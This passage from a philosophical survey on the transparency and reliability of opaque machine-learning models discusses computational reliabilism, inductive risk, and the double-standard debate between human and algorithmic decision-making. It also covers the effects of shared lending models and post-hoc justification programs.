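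Grote also thinks computational reliabilism is a promising research programme but is too vague about how accurate and robust a medical model must be. That criticism concerned a 2021 version of the theory. The 2026 version describes the indicators in more detail, but Durán still leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict.

Defining reliability as being right "most of the time" also gives little information about how bad the errors are. Durán mentions Humphreys's objection that errors can be serious even when they are too rare to affect the statistics. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* focuses on the consequences of error. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Sullivan argues that when a mistake would do more harm, people need stronger outside evidence for what a model seems to show and more transparency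 about how it reaches its results.

Sullivan compares two image networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance matters, which independently supports the kind of pattern the network uses. The other network classifies people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its developers presented it as support for a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. The supposed link with facial structure is scientifically controversial, and accepting it wrongly could encourage discrimination. The researchers' heatmaps showed that the network gave a lot of weight to features like makeup and hairstyle, so its accuracy was poor evidence for a theory about facial structure.

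Sullivan's argument is about using models to explain and understand the world, and leaves open whether the same standard should apply to deploying them. Higher-stakes deployments call for more evidence. More testing could provide it, but testing can become impractical. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95 percent confident that a fatal fault affects fewer than one patient in 10,000. By the earlier calculation, it would need about 30,000 randomly chosen patients with confirmed diagnoses and no sign of the fault. If the hospital can't collect that many, knowing the rule may be a more practical way to rule out at least some dangerous faults.

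### Are people any less opaque?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics of opaque models often apply a double standard. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but nobody can see how the judge's brain weighed them, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Judges sometimes decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it. The paper also cites research suggesting that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, even though they try to be impartial. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

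They support a right to explanation, but they want explanations to resemble the reasons people give each other. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate if they had done no more than 10 percent of their driving at night. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, later argued that such explanations are often sufficient for judging whether a decision is justified, as long as they also let people track the system's behaviour. This requirement brings the position closer to rule transparency. An explanation that left out the lender's browser condition wouldn't meet it, because people couldn't use that explanation to predict the lender's decisions.

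Critics of the double-standard argument can reply that institutions can write down rules, require reasons and let other people challenge them, all without reading an official's mind. A loan officer who refuses someone whose debts are 20 percent of income, and records the reason as "debts above 40 percent of income", leaves evidence of a false statement. Zerilli and colleagues answer that appeals offer limited protection, since they often require permission and higher courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. They accept that committees are a better example, because members often have to justify their views to one another.

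Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if models can be as transparent as people, what remains hidden is more dangerous in models. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments and work in broadly similar ways, so people have some idea of what mistakes to expect from each other. Models are trained on very different data and toward different goals, and they change quickly. A model trained on biased decisions could therefore discriminate in ways that people would not and that nobody has thought to look for.

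People tend to make similar kinds of mistakes, but not all in the same cases. Suppose loan officers at three banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only one good applicant in 1,000 will be refused by all three. If the banks instead use the same model with the same error rate, they will all refuse the same 10 percent. Real loan officers share some prejudices, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but applicants still lose the chance of a second opinion when the banks share a model.

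In reply to a similar argument, Zerilli and colleagues point out that some human decisions, such as a supreme court's, also affect millions of people. A wider impact calls for more transparency from people and machines alike. This standard is the same for both in principle, but it would still require more transparency from a model used by every bank than from a single loan officer.

An opaque model can also be easier to check for a suspected bias than an equally opaque person. An auditor can submit thousands of slightly different applications to an ordinary lending model, and the earlier ones won't affect its later decisions. Nobody could test a loan officer this way, because the officer would get tired and remember earlier applications. Even the fictitious résumés described earlier measured discrimination across many employers, not the habits of one person.

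But this advantage weakens the case for holding people and machines to the same standard. Zerilli and colleagues allow that a stricter standard for machines could be reasonable if they became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They wrote in 2018 that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that machines also had greater potential for transparency. If a model's decisions can be made more transparent than a person's, it seems reasonable for regulators to ask for that transparency.

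### How a decision was reached and why it is correct

Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's browser, and it refuses someone whose debts are 70 percent of their income. The decision is correct because of the debts, although the model reached it from the browser alone. Some philosophers argue that decision-makers need to know only why a decision is correct, not how the model reached it.

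One proposal is to add a second program that gives reasons in favor of each decision, whether or not the model used them. If the model refused a loan to someone with large debts, the program would cite the debts, and the loan officer could check whether they justified the refusal. If the model refused someone with low debts and an excellent record, the program would have to give a weak or false reason, and the officer could overrule the model.

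This could help officers catch errors in individual cases, if they can recognise a bad argument, but it is less useful for finding a fault in the rule. The program's argument for refusing one applicant might be that debts of 38 percent of income are close to the limit. Its argument for approving another might be that debts of 39 percent are within the limit. An officer who sees only one of these files could accept either argument.

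Supporters of this approach recommend regular audits to check that the justifications are consistent, and an audit could expose this contradiction. The auditors would then know that the lender was treating similar applicants differently, but not that the browser was the reason, since it wouldn't appear in the program's arguments.
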